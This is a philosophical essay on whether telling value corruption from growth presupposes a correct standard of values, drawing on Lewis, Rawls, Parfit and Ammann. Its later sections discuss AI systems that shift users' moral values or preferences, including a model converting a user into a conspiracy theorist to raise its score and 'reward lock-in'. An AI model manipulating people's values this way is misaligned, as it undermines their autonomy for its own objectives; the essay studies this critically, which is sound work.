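# Whether Telling Value Corruption from Growth Presupposes a Correct Standard of Values

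## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People come to care about new things and stop caring about old ones. We call some of these changes growth, others corruption, and many neither. The basis for this distinction is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true. Some philosophers hold that nobody can call a change corruption without assuming a correct standard of values, one that would hold even if no one accepted it. Others think it is enough to consider how the change came about, the person's own standards, or the standards of whoever is judging.

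A parent who has neglected their children for years may come to care about them, and a devoted parent may stop caring. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) asked 803 Americans about similar changes. Participants read stories about people who used to live one way and now live another, and roughly half read each story with the change reversed. One story, taken from an older vignette about a "deadbeat father", concerned a parent. On a scale from −100 (very bad) to 100 (very good), participants rated the parent's change for the better 83.5 on average and the change for the worse −75.0.

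Nobody needs a theory to tell which of these two cases is growth and which is corruption. But both changes involve the same two ways of caring and differ only in which comes first, so we can't tell them apart just by listing the values involved. It seems we must also rank those values, which raises the question of what the ranking is based on.

Appealing to a person's true self may not let us avoid ranking values. On this approach, the reformed parent has become who they really were, and the neglectful one has lost touch with it. Lee and Feldman found that participants saw good changes as truer to a person's deepest self than bad ones (6.81 against 5.23 on a nine-point scale). But when the changes were political, the ratings varied with the rater's politics. Liberals gave 6.11 to changes in a liberal direction, such as a sexist becoming egalitarian, and 4.89 to changes in a conservative direction,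 such as an atheist becoming religious. Conservatives gave 5.57 and 6.63 respectively. The data do not prove which judgement comes first, but they fit the suspicion that people find the true self wherever they already find good values. If so, we cannot use the true self to determine which values are good.

Value change is a change in what a person or society cares about for its own sake, and not merely in beliefs about how to get it. In *Mere Christianity*, C. S. Lewis (1952) denies that the English made a moral advance when they stopped executing witches, because they had simply stopped believing in them. Similarly, he argues, a man is not humane for setting no mousetraps if he thinks the house has no mice. Corruption is value change for the worse, and growth is value change for the better. Some value changes are presumably neither, such as when a dog lover becomes a cat lover.

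### Judging by process and judging by content

A procedural criterion judges a value change only by how it came about, such as whether the person knew the relevant facts or was being manipulated. A substantive criterion judges the change at least partly by whether the resulting values are good. A substantive criterion easily distinguishes the two parents, because caring for one's children is good and neglecting them is not. A procedural criterion can distinguish them only by their histories, so if those histories are alike in every respect relevant to the criterion, it must give both parents the same verdict.

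The classic account of the different kinds of procedure is about justice, and comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999). In perfect procedural justice, we know beforehand what a fair result is and have a procedure sure to produce it. Rawls's example is several people dividing a cake, where equal shares are assumed to be fair. If the person who cuts the cake takes the last piece, that person will cut equally to get the largest share possible. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. We know that the right result is a conviction if and only if the defendant committed the offence, but no set of rules reaches it every time. In pure procedural justice, nobody can identify the fair result beforehand. Rawls's example is gambling. If the players bet voluntarily, at fair odds and without cheating, then the money is fairly distributed at the end, whoever holds it.

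A philosopher who proposes to judge value changes by their process might mean either of two things. Careful reflection may be like a trial, in which case it is only evidence that the resulting values are good. A person could reflect impeccably and still end up with bad values, just as a well-run court can convict an innocent man. Or reflection may be like gambling, where any result is fair if the game was fair, and the values someone reaches are right because they reached them that way. Only the second view does without an independent standard for the result.

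Rawls attaches conditions to the gambling model that matter when we apply it to values. The players must actually have placed the bets. Almost any distribution of cash *could* have come out of fair gambling, so that possibility alone doesn't justify a distribution. Likewise, almost any set of values could have come out of somebody's honest reflection. The bets also need fair background conditions, and a theory of value change would have to specify those conditions without tacitly relying on the values the process is meant to produce. Rawls also hedges, calling the final distribution "fair, or at least not unfair", and he treats all the possible distributions as equally fair. Fairness of this sort might keep a change from counting as corruption, but it is harder to see how it could make the change growth, because no outcome of a fair bet is better than another.

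### Realism and anti-realism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, or "stance-independently". Anti-realism here means any view that denies there are such truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the difference with a diamond. The diamond is carbon whatever we think about it, and we could all be wrong about that. It may also be worth $1,000, but only because of what people think it is worth. A realist thinks the badness of neglecting one's children is like the diamond being carbon, while many anti-realists think it is more like the price.

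Subjectivism holds that moral truth depends on the attitudes of some person or group. The word is also used more narrowly, for the view that moral judgements report the speaker's own attitudes. Constructivism holds that normative truths are whatever follows from the standpoint of an agent who already values things. Expressivism holds that moral judgements express attitudes and do not describe facts. On A. J. Ayer's early version, someone who says "Stealing money is wrong" does little more than say "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. Later expressivists, the quasi-realists, try to show that expressivists can still speak of moral truth and error.

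There are also error theorists, who think that moral judgements aim at truth but are never true, much as an atheist thinks about claims about God. Most anti-realists are not error theorists, and an anti-realist need not think that anything goes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, we can still know a fact that depends on us, as dealers know the price of diamonds. Anti-realism is also different from relativism. Someone could believe that different duties bind different castes and that this is an objective fact, which would make them both a relativist and a realist.

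### The argument for presupposition

The best-known case for the claim that corruption and growth presuppose a correct standard is Lewis's. He argues that calling one morality better than another means measuring both against a standard, which must be different from either. He had made the point more fiercely in *The Poison of Subjectivism* (Lewis, 1967), an essay that Gardom (2017), in *Francis Gardom revisits a classic*, traces to the summer 1943 issue of *Religion in Life*. He writes there that unless the measuring rod is independent of the things it measures, "progress and decadence are alike meaningless words". He is particularly hard on the reformer who says that "good" means what society has conditioned us to like, and then wonders whether it might be *better* to condition us differently, without saying by what measure it would be better.

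Lewis had nations and historical ages in mind, but the reasoning applies just as well to one person. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Corruption is value change for the worse, and growth is value change for the better.
2. "Worse" and "better" need a standard that ranks the old values against the new ones.
3. The candidates are the old values, the new values, and a standard independent of both.
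4. By the old values, the old values come out best, so every change is a loss. By the new values, the new ones come out best, so every change is a gain. Neither can separate corruption from growth.
5. So the distinction needs a standard independent of both.
6. A standard independent of both is one that holds whatever anyone thinks.

Steps 1 to 5 require only something outside the two sets of values we are comparing. Step 6 adds realism. Lewis moves from one to the other within a sentence or two, and much of the later dispute is about whether that move is justified.

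Even if every step is sound, the argument shows only that the distinction needs a correct standard, not that such a standard exists. Lewis adds that we do think some moralities better than others, and concludes that there is a "Real Morality" for them to be nearer to or further from. One can also accept the argument and deny that there is a standard. Rachels's textbook *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* describes cultural relativists who agree that calling a custom correct implies an independent standard, deny that there is one, and conclude that no custom is correct or incorrect. The sociologist William Graham Sumner took this line when he wrote that "the notion of right is in the folkways" and not outside them. Rachels finds relativism implausible, and Oxford University Press's summary of his argument lists the loss of moral progress among the consequences that make it so. An error theorist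 can also accept all six steps and say that values have changed but have never grown or been corrupted.

Anti-realists who want to keep the distinction have to break the argument somewhere, and they deny step 2, step 4 or step 6.

Those who favour a pure procedure deny step 2. They agree that "worse" needs a standard, but they say the standard can rank the histories of values without ranking the values themselves. As with the gamblers, the difficulty is whether this lets us call values "worse" or only "not fairly arrived at".

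Subjectivists and constructivists tend to deny step 4. A person's values do not always rank best when judged by those same values. Someone who values honesty may notice that they prize loyalty in a way that makes them lie, and conclude that they should care less about loyalty. Lewis gives one of the clearest examples of a change that people could approve by their old values. The Stoics and Confucians forbade treating others in ways one would hate to be treated oneself, and Christianity went further with "Do as you would be done by". Lewis calls this a real moral advance, because anyone who accepted the old maxim would recognise the new one as an extension of it. He calls Nietzsche's ethics a mere innovation, because one could accept it only by scrapping the old morality. People can therefore judge changes by their old values without condemning every departure from them. Lewis would reply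 that this is possible only because the traditional maxims are objectively valid. That may be true, but it is a further premise, and people could recognise the new maxim as an extension of the old one in the same way even if neither were objectively valid.

Expressivists, and some subjectivists, deny step 6. I can measure the change in the neglectful parent's values by my own, which are independent of the parent's earlier and later values but still depend on what I think. Lewis replies in *Mere Christianity* that if by "New York" each of us meant only the town in our own head, nobody's idea of New York could be truer than anyone else's. He is right about imaginary towns, but the diamond shows that people can be wrong even about something that depends on people. A dealer who values the stone at $50 has made a mistake, although its price depends entirely on people. But people cannot all be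 permanently wrong about a price. The case for step 6 is strongest when we want to say, as we sometimes do, that a whole society's values went bad while everyone in it approved.

Finding out what ordinary people mean when they call a change corrupt probably wouldn't settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that many of the surveys meant to test whether people believe in objective morality seem instead to test whether they think moral truth is the same for everyone, which an anti-realist can also believe.

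### Three meanings of "correct standard"

"Correct standard" can mean a stance-independent truth about which values are good. It can also mean the standard of the agent whose values are changing, or the standard of the person judging the change, who takes that standard to be correct in the ordinary way we all take our own convictions to be correct.

All three standards are likely to give the same verdict on the devoted parent who stops caring. A realist will say that neglecting one's children is bad whatever anyone thinks, the parent would have been horrified a year earlier, and we are horrified now. Because the verdicts coincide, we can't tell from this case which standard our judgment depends on. Philosophers therefore use stranger cases, in which cruelty is acceptable by a cruel man's own standards, or the judge's politics determine what looks like growth. If "correct standard" covers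 all three meanings, the question becomes nearly trivial, since anyone who ranks two sets of values uses some standard to do it. The interesting question is whether telling corruption from growth requires a stance-independent standard.

This is also why "substantive" does not mean "realist", although people often run the two together. Whether a criterion is procedural or substantive depends on what we look at when we judge a change. Realism and anti-realism disagree about what makes the judgement correct. The two questions cut across each other:

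| | Judges the change by its process | Judges the change by its content |
|---|---|---|
| **Realist** | Trusts informed, unpressured reflection as a guide to moral truths that hold anyway, as a court trusts its rules of evidence | Calls a turn to cruelty corruption because cruelty is bad whatever anyone thinks |
| **Anti-realist** | Holds that the right kind of reflection makes its result right, as fair betting does | Calls a turn to cruelty corruption because cruelty offends against standards that the agent or the judge holds |

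Some views do belong in the bottom right-hand cell, though newcomers tend to think it is empty. An anti-realist who hates cruelty can condemn a man's coming to enjoy it because of what he now enjoys, without asking how he changed. Asked what makes her right, she will point to attitudes, the man's or her own, where a realist would point to a fact that holds without them.

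## Three people who come to love jazz: judging a change by its process alone

*The Value Change Problem* (2023), a sequence of online essays by the researcher Nora Ammann, describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel doesn't care for it at first, and sleeps through part of a concert he attends with a friend who loves it. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. After a difficult start, he comes to love the music as his friend does. Elsa comes to love jazz after joining a cult that venerates it and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make every member love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks what a platform shows each user, leads Finley to a run of videos about its joys. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, and goes to concerts and reads books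 about jazz.

Ammann thinks that Daniel's change is largely unproblematic, that Elsa's is largely problematic, and that Finley's is a mix of the two. Most people would probably agree. The neglectful parent and the devoted one ended up with different values, so we could tell them apart by those values. Daniel, Elsa and Finley all end up loving jazz, and there is nothing wrong with that. If we still judge their changes differently, it must be because of how they came to love it.

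Ammann says Daniel's change has "legitimacy" and Elsa's lacks it. She takes the word from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of political institutions. We might think a government is legitimate because it won a fair election, even if we dislike its policies. She allows that legitimacy comes in degrees, that some cases are borderline, and that some changes may be neither legitimate nor illegitimate.

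### Why she judges the process

Ammann argues that when someone's values change, so does the framework by which they would judge the result. This makes it unclear on what basis anyone could call the change itself good or bad. When a reader asked where she had shown this, she admitted that she had left it implicit and pointed to the work of two philosophers. L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, and Agnes Callard writes about aspiration, the attempt to acquire a value one does not yet fully grasp. Both ask how a change can be rational if it looks irrational to the old self and rational to the new one.

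Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* introduces the same puzzle by comparing the decision to take an umbrella on a walk with the decision to have a child. Whether I should take the umbrella depends on how likely rain is and how much I mind getting wet, and I will mind about as much at the end of the walk as at the beginning. Having a child may change what I value, so I have to decide whether to use the values I have now or those I expect to have later.

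This is close to step 4 of Lewis's argument, that the old and new values each come out better when judged by their own standard. Lewis concluded that we need a third standard. Ammann instead ranks the histories, and so in effect denies step 2.

Her reason for doing this is weaker than it looks. A bystander's framework doesn't change when Elsa's does, so a bystander can judge the result by the same values before and after. And the person's own framework often survives the change. Ammann distinguishes three kinds of value change. Anna gives up meat because she has changed her mind about the moral status of animals, which replaces one value with another. Bob comes to value compassion while still valuing courage. Clara used to think honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true ones. Anna's old and new values conflict, but Clara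 can recognise her new idea of honesty as an improvement by the standard of her old one, and Bob still has everything he used to judge by. Daniel is like Bob, since he gains a love of jazz and, as far as we know, gives up nothing for it. So the shifting framework is a rather mild problem in the case meant to illustrate the procedural approach.

Another reader objected that none of this is value change, because our fundamental values are the ones we would never want to lose, and only our views about how to serve them change. Perhaps Daniel always wanted pleasure and has now found a new source of it. Ammann had discussed this idea in an earlier essay. We can explain a liking for chocolate by a deeper liking for tasty food, and that by a still deeper liking for pleasure, but this kind of explanation fits whatever happens. We can't predict whether someone will take to jazz from knowing that he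 seeks pleasure. There may still be fixed values underneath, but Daniel now cares about jazz for its own sake, and that is enough to make his case a value change.

### Self-determination and the ability to stop

Ammann's criterion combines how far the person determined the change herself with how far she can still "course-correct", meaning slow, halt or redirect the process if she chooses.

Daniel does well on both. He went looking for jazz because he suspected it had something to offer, and he could have given up at any time. Elsa may have freely chosen her first meetings with the cult, but the cult then exploited her psychology in ways that undermined her control. Ammann concludes that Finley's case has features of both legitimate and illegitimate change. Nobody drugged or coerced Finley, but Finley had no inkling that jazz was worth pursuing and just saw the videos. Commercial interests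 shaped the platform's recommendations more than any wish to broaden Finley's horizons, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to step back.

Several different considerations count against Finley, but being passive, or even unable to stop the music, doesn't seem to be the main trouble. Suppose there had been no platform, and Finley had come to love jazz because a neighbour practised the saxophone every evening. Finley would have been just as passive and less able to stop the music, yet few people would find this change suspicious.

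Perhaps the trouble is whose purposes the influence serves. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about robots that adapt to their users, defines manipulation partly as exploiting how people think or feel to serve a designer's objectives at the expense of the user's "reflective interests". Influence may be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. But the company's motives bear on Ammann's criterion only if they make the company more likely to weaken Finley's control. One of her readers also pointed out that most current recommenders are optimised only for the next click, so any effect on people's values is a side effect. Ammann agreed and attributed the pressure to the economic system around the software, so perhaps nobody intended Finley to love jazz.

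### Which influences leave a person self-determined?

To judge only the process, the criterion has to distinguish the cult's influence from the friend's without assuming which values are good. It can't rule out all outside influence, because that would also rule out the influence of Daniel's friend.

A commenter on Ammann's essay tried three rules and found a problem with each. The first was that a change is illegitimate if it comes from something that breaches the boundary of the person, such as an iron bar through the skull, or heroin. But antidepressants also get into the brain and can change what someone cares about, and the commenter thought it absurd to call recovery from depression illegitimate. The second rule was that the person must take the drug voluntarily, but a patient might agree to a drug without knowing that, in their unusual case, it will cause schizophrenia. The third was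 that the person must approve of the predictable effects in advance. To test this rule, the commenter imagined a pill that makes you 1% more like a mass murderer and comes with a million dollars. A peaceful person might accept the first pill, and each pill makes the next one easier to accept.

In each of these examples, we reject the rule because of the result. We conclude that a rule against recovery must be wrong because recovery is good, and that a rule permitting schizophrenia and murderousness must be wrong because they are bad. The jazz case can't show that our judgment depends on the result, because its result is harmless. The commenter ended up with a substantive view, that we should tolerate a wide range of values but none outside it. Someone replied in the thread that the limits are hard to specify, and that common sense about them has changed dramatically over the centuries. Ammann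 had already granted in her essay that self-determination doesn't settle everything, and she proposed to test her account next on parenting and education.

A more promising way to keep the criterion procedural is to judge an influence by whether it leaves the person more or less able to reflect and change course. Depression can weaken that ability and treatment can restore it, so antidepressants may pass where heroin fails. The test would also help with children, because although a small child can't halt or redirect her upbringing, some upbringings produce adults who can question what they learned. It doesn't favour jazz over chess, but it does assume that the capacity for self-direction is worth having, which a community that prizes obedience might dispute. And if the murder pill leaves people fully able to reflect, the test gives the wrong answer about it, or at least an answer that has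 little to do with what worries us about the pill.

The words "if she so chooses" raise a further difficulty. Suppose that a year after joining, Elsa is off the drugs and the cult leaves its doors unlocked. She could leave if she chose to, but she would never choose to, because the cult has changed what she wants. If the ability to leave is enough, her continued devotion is legitimate, and a cult can make its members' devotion legitimate by changing their wants so thoroughly that they never choose to leave. If it isn't enough, we need to explain why the cult's effect on her choices disqualifies them while the friend's effect on Daniel's doesn't. We might say that she didn't determine her present wants herself, but that is what we were trying to explain. We might instead ask whether the cult's methods would have instilled any value, whatever it was, but that is a separate criterion with its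 own difficulties.

Elsa's case isn't so unusual. A reader of the sequence remarked that powerful people have caused much of the value change in history for their own ends, citing jingoism and the love of career success. The person who replied agreed and added that nobody ever fully escapes their ideological context. If so, influences like Elsa's and Finley's have done much to shape the selves that do the determining. That wouldn't make self-determination meaningless, since Ammann treats it as a matter of degree, but it would mean that we can't measure changes against a self that no one has influenced.

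### Tests of this kind in work on AI

Ammann raises the problem because of artificial intelligence. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the 2023 conference version of her argument, has three premises: human values are malleable, some changes to them are legitimate and others not, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect them. She concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate change nor prevent legitimate change. For example, an AI assistant might be able to satisfy someone more easily after narrowing their tastes to burgers and fries. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) provides some evidence for the third premise. In its experiment, chatbots moved people's moral judgements in a chosen direction, stricter or more lenient, and the shifts persisted for 14 days.

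Several recent papers propose tests much like hers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that users might come to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't authentically their own, or act against their values. They reject training assistants to embody predetermined "good" values, and say that people must discover their values for themselves. In one of their examples, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If a conversation with an assistant pressures this person, without their noticing, into putting economic needs above the environment, or the reverse, the resulting judgement is inauthentic.

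Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the assistant later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This supports Ammann's suspicion that we can't judge an influence by whether people like it at the time. It is less clear how to apply authenticity to Daniel, because he had no existing love of jazz for his new judgement to be true to, only an inkling that there was something to love.

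Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn some of these ideas into mathematics. They propose several limits on how an AI system may change a person's preferences, and two of them are easy to try out on the jazz lovers. The first is reflective endorsement:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) < \varepsilon$$

Here τ is the whole history of the interaction, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it, and D measures how dissatisfied a person with those preferences would be with that history. Dissatisfaction must stay below a tolerance ε. Elsa easily meets this condition, because by the end she is delighted that she joined the cult.

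The second limit bounds the amount of influence:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t) \le B$$

At each time t, Δ is the distance between the preferences we expect the person to have under the influence and those we expect under some baseline. The sum of these distances must not exceed a budget B, and the distance at each step has its own cap. If the baseline is life without the cult, Elsa's preferences have moved a long way. But compared with life without his friend, Daniel's may have moved just as far. The cap on each step would distinguish the two cases only if the cult works faster than the friend. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on context, and that in education it might be a human tutor. We could therefore compare Daniel's friend to a tutor, and Daniel's change would pass the test. But we would then be assuming that the friend is like a teacher and the cult isn't, which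 is the distinction we wanted the test to provide.

Elsa might well fail two of Kanwal and Tran's other limits, which forbid worsening the factual errors behind someone's preferences and favour keeping a person's options open. But Kanwal and Tran concede that their approach is underdetermined without "further normative commitments about which changes should count as improvements". They give the example of people whose preferences already involve addiction, discrimination or violence, for whom limiting outside influence may just preserve the harm. They also describe an earlier attempt by Carroll and colleagues to avoid taking sides, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, but perhaps little else would in realistic situations.

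*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls for both process safeguards and independent measures of well-being where AI can shape preferences. The safeguards are reflective endorsement, disclosure, reversibility and the ability to contest the influence. The well-being measures look at how people's lives go, whatever the process was.

Even a good process test needs information about the process, which outsiders often don't have. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When the same pair of patients came up again, participants changed their answer about 6–20% of the time on average. Keswani and colleagues want to count changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or wandering attention, but people's choices alone don't show what caused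 a change. Some participants, for example, came to rely on fewer features of the patients over time, which may have been because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were getting tired.

### Legitimate change and good change

The jazz case shows that process matters, because we object to what the cult did to Elsa and can't explain the objection by pointing to her love of jazz. But it doesn't follow that a good process is enough, or that a legitimate change is always growth.

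A commenter challenged Ammann on this, saying that some value changes may be like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Both my present self and a better-informed future self might approve of such a change, even though I couldn't reverse it once it had begun. The commenter suggested that the change could be acceptable without being legitimate. Ammann found the example somewhat persuasive, and agreed that people may sometimes be better off committing themselves to a change for a while. But she doubted that there is a single better-informed self to consult, and asked how we could use its opinion when we don't know what it is.

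She also accepted that her criterion has "limited ambition" and will sometimes forbid good changes. For example, she wrote that it would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button came with some sophisticated process that made the change legitimate for everyone involved. She would still keep legitimacy as the test, because she fears that giving it up risks much worse fates.

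If a change can be good and illegitimate, it can presumably also be bad and legitimate. A man might suspect that there is something bracing about despising the weak. He reads books that recommend it, seeks out people who practise it, finds it hard at first and could stop whenever he liked. Eventually he despises the weak wholeheartedly. His change has every feature that made Daniel's legitimate, but hardly anyone would call it growth. The chatbot experiment raises a milder form of the same problem. If chatbots use the same methods to make one person stricter and another more lenient, a procedural criterion must treat the two changes alike, which leaves open whether either is an improvement.

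Ammann's defence of legitimacy also seems to need an answer to that question. Fearing "much worse fates" means having some idea of which fates are worse. Elsewhere she draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that, because we have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, we should protect people's freedom to change their minds. In Rawls's terms, this makes a legitimate process more like a trial than a fair bet. We value it because it helps us avoid mistakes, so there must be something to be mistaken about. This needn't be a stance-independent truth, but it can't just be whatever the process produces. She also argues that a society that arbitrarily stopped people from pursuing new values would be authoritarian. This defence doesn't depend on where the pursuit leads, so it gives us as much reason not to interfere with the man who learns to despise the weak as with Daniel.

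Suppose the police break up the cult, and Elsa, sober and free, finds that she still loves jazz. The cult wronged her, and on Ammann's account the change was illegitimate. But it would be odd to tell her to give up jazz. If the cult had taught her to love informing on her neighbours, we would want her to lose that love, and we would want the same for someone who had come to it as freely as Daniel came to love jazz.

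## The Russian nobleman: judging a change by the agent's earlier or later standards

A man can come to despise the weak freely and knowingly, so a good process doesn't guarantee good values. Another approach is to ask the person whose values are changing what he thinks of the change. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks for the land back only as "his corrupted later self". His ideals do fade, and in middle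 age he asks her to let him revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise.

The young man can call the change corruption before it happens by comparing the man he may become with the ideals he already has. He doesn't need a stance-independent truth about landownership. This is the simplest form of the own-standards reply, the anti-realist proposal that corruption is change the agent's own standards would condemn. On this proposal, not every change is corruption. The Russian objects to the change he foresees, but Daniel had nothing against loving jazz before he came to love it, and many people who love jazz wouldn't much mind if they stopped.

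Parfit himself asks whether the wife is still bound by her promise. He thinks the person to whom we made a promise can usually release us from it. If I ask you never to give me cigarettes, you may ignore me when I beg for one, but only because addiction clouds my judgement. Someone whose mind is clear can withdraw his earlier request, whatever it said. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

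Even if the Russian's mind is clear in middle age and his wife knows it, Parfit says she can still think herself bound by her promise if she believes that the young man she married has, in a sense, ceased to exist. On this view, only the young man could release her, and her husband is at most his later self. Parfit finds this way of thinking natural, although he admits that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins. A bank robber can't escape blame by saying that only his past self robbed the bank this morning, but the wife is sincere, because it is the young man she loves.

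None of this shows that the later self is worse. Parfit also speaks of later selves when people change for the better, as when a pleasure-seeking Italian youth became St Francis. So calling a later self "corrupted" requires some further basis, which in the Russian's speech is his ideals. The middle-aged Russian may have every right to release his wife and still have changed for the worse, just as the general's troops should obey his order to retreat even though it may have been the worse order.

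### The slaveholder's heir

Parfit's story can be reversed. Suppose a young man in the American South in the 1840s will inherit a plantation and the people enslaved on it. He believes slavery is just and that he has a duty to keep the estate as his father kept it. But he knows he may become an abolitionist, as two of his cousins have. He signs a deed that will prevent him from freeing anyone without his wife's consent, and asks her to promise never to give it. He tells her that his convictions are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks for her consent as his corrupted later self. In middle age he becomes an abolitionist and asks her to consent.

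Suppose both men change gradually, through the same mixture of reading, conversation and growing older. Nobody deceives or pressures either of them, and each could have stopped at any point. As young men, they condemn the change in advance, equally strongly. Afterwards they approve of it wholeheartedly and think their younger selves were foolish. Each holds his early convictions from age 18 to 43, and his later ones from then until he dies at 73.

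People usually judge that the Russian was corrupted and the heir grew. Someone who has doubts about socialism may be less sure about the Russian, much as the liberals and conservatives in Lee and Feldman's study disagreed about political changes. We can replace the Russian with an abolitionist's son who fears that he will come to accept slavery, and later does. This man and the heir hold the same two sets of values in opposite orders, like the neglectful parent and the devoted one.

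To judge the men by their own standards, we need a rule for choosing which of those standards count. Four possible rules follow.

| Rule | The Russian | The slaveholder's heir |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self decides | Corruption | Corruption |
| The later self decides | Growth | Growth |
| Both selves must agree | No verdict | No verdict |
| The standards held longest decide | Growth | Growth |
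| *Usual verdict* | *Corruption* | *Growth* |

If we judge a change by the agent's earlier standards, we reach the usual verdict on the Russian nobleman but the wrong one on the heir. We would also have to call St Francis's conversion a corruption if he had dreaded it in his youth.

If the later self decides, we reach the right verdict on the heir but the wrong one on the Russian. Later selves do have some claim to be trusted, since they have lived with the results. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a paper about how people's judgements of language models change with experience, draws on psychological research showing that judgements made on reflection can differ systematically from those made in the moment, and can take in consequences that people hadn't considered. But Kanwal and Tran review evidence that weakens the case for relying on later approval. After making a choice, people often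 come to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less, especially if their preferences were weak or uncertain. People also persist in failing projects because they have already invested in them. So a man's approval of what he has become may be partly a result of the change itself.

Requiring both selves to agree works well for changes like Clara's, because her old self could recognise her new idea of honesty as an improvement. But the Russian and the heir each reject what their other self believes, so the rule can't be used to judge their changes, which are the kind we most want to judge.

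Each man held his later standards longer, for 30 years against 25 for the earlier ones. If both men had died at 60, they would have held the later standards for only 17 years, and both changes would have been corruption when judged by the standards held longest. It is hard to believe that the Russian's loss of his ideals was corruption until he was 68 and growth after that.

More rules of this kind, such as weighing each self's standards by how strongly he holds them, wouldn't help. They depend only on when a man held each set of convictions, how strongly he held them, and what each of his selves thinks of the other. Those facts are the same for both men, so any such rule must give both the same verdict. If the usual verdicts are right, they must depend on something else, and the obvious candidate is the content of the convictions. The heir starts out wanting to keep people enslaved and ends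 up wanting to free them.

This symmetry argument doesn't establish moral realism. An anti-realist could abandon the usual verdicts and say that each man's change was corruption by his earlier standards and growth by his later ones, and that there is nothing more to say. Or she could keep the usual verdicts and base them on her own hatred of slavery.

The argument also doesn't make a man's own standards irrelevant. Both men abandoned something they had thought essential to themselves, and both wives may feel that they owe something to the man they married. We would still want the heir's wife to break her promise, but we can't infer from this whether her husband grew, because the enslaved people have a claim to freedom that no promise between husband and wife could override. They would have that claim even if he had never changed his mind.

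### A formal version of the choice

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this choice between selves a mathematical form. They want to know what an AI system should do for people whose preferences it can change. They start from a standard model of decisions made in steps, the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the system takes an action $a$, and a reward function $R$ gives the result a score. In their version, the score also depends on the person's "cognitive state" $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates things, and the system's actions can change $\theta$. The total score over $H$ steps is

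$$U=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

We can't calculate this total until we choose a $\theta$. Using $\theta_0$ scores every step by the person's initial standards, using $\theta_H$ scores every step by his final standards, and using $\theta_t$ scores each step by the standards he has at that step.

Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. At each step, the system either shows him some or does nothing. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 points to each step at which the system does nothing and −100 to each step at which it shows him conspiracy theories. Once he believes in them, he gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to being shown more. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state at the next step.

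Suppose one system never shows Bob conspiracies and another always does, for three steps each. Bob's initial self would give the first system 3 × 10 = 30 and the second 3 × (−100) = −300. His final self would still give the first system 30, because that system leaves him unchanged, but would give the second 3 × 100 = 300, because by then it has made him a believer. If Bob scores each step as he is at the time, the second system loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at each of the next two.

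| Whose preferences count | Never show conspiracies | Always show conspiracies | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial self | 30 | −300 | Never |
| Bob's final self | 30 | 300 | Always |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Always |

Carroll and colleagues propose a test on which no possible self may prefer that the system do nothing. This resembles requiring both selves to agree. Bob's natural self loses 110 points every time the system shows him a conspiracy theory, so the system may never show him one.

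The step-by-step rule resembles the rule about the standards held longest and has a similar flaw. With only two steps, showing Bob conspiracies would score −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone would score 20. So the system should leave him alone if there are two steps and convert him if there are three. Carroll and colleagues consider the reply that Bob's natural self should object more strongly when there are more steps, so that converting him never scores higher. But Bob's converted self could raise his own scores in response, and his natural self could raise his again. The same problem would arise if we weighed the Russian's two selves by the strength of their convictions.

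Serving people's initial preferences doesn't always protect them from unwanted change. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that serves his initial preferences will keep him one, and will convert him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". The heir uses his deed to attempt something similar by law. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry, after which he hates being a poet. The system follows the earlier self's standards and so produces a later self who rejects them.

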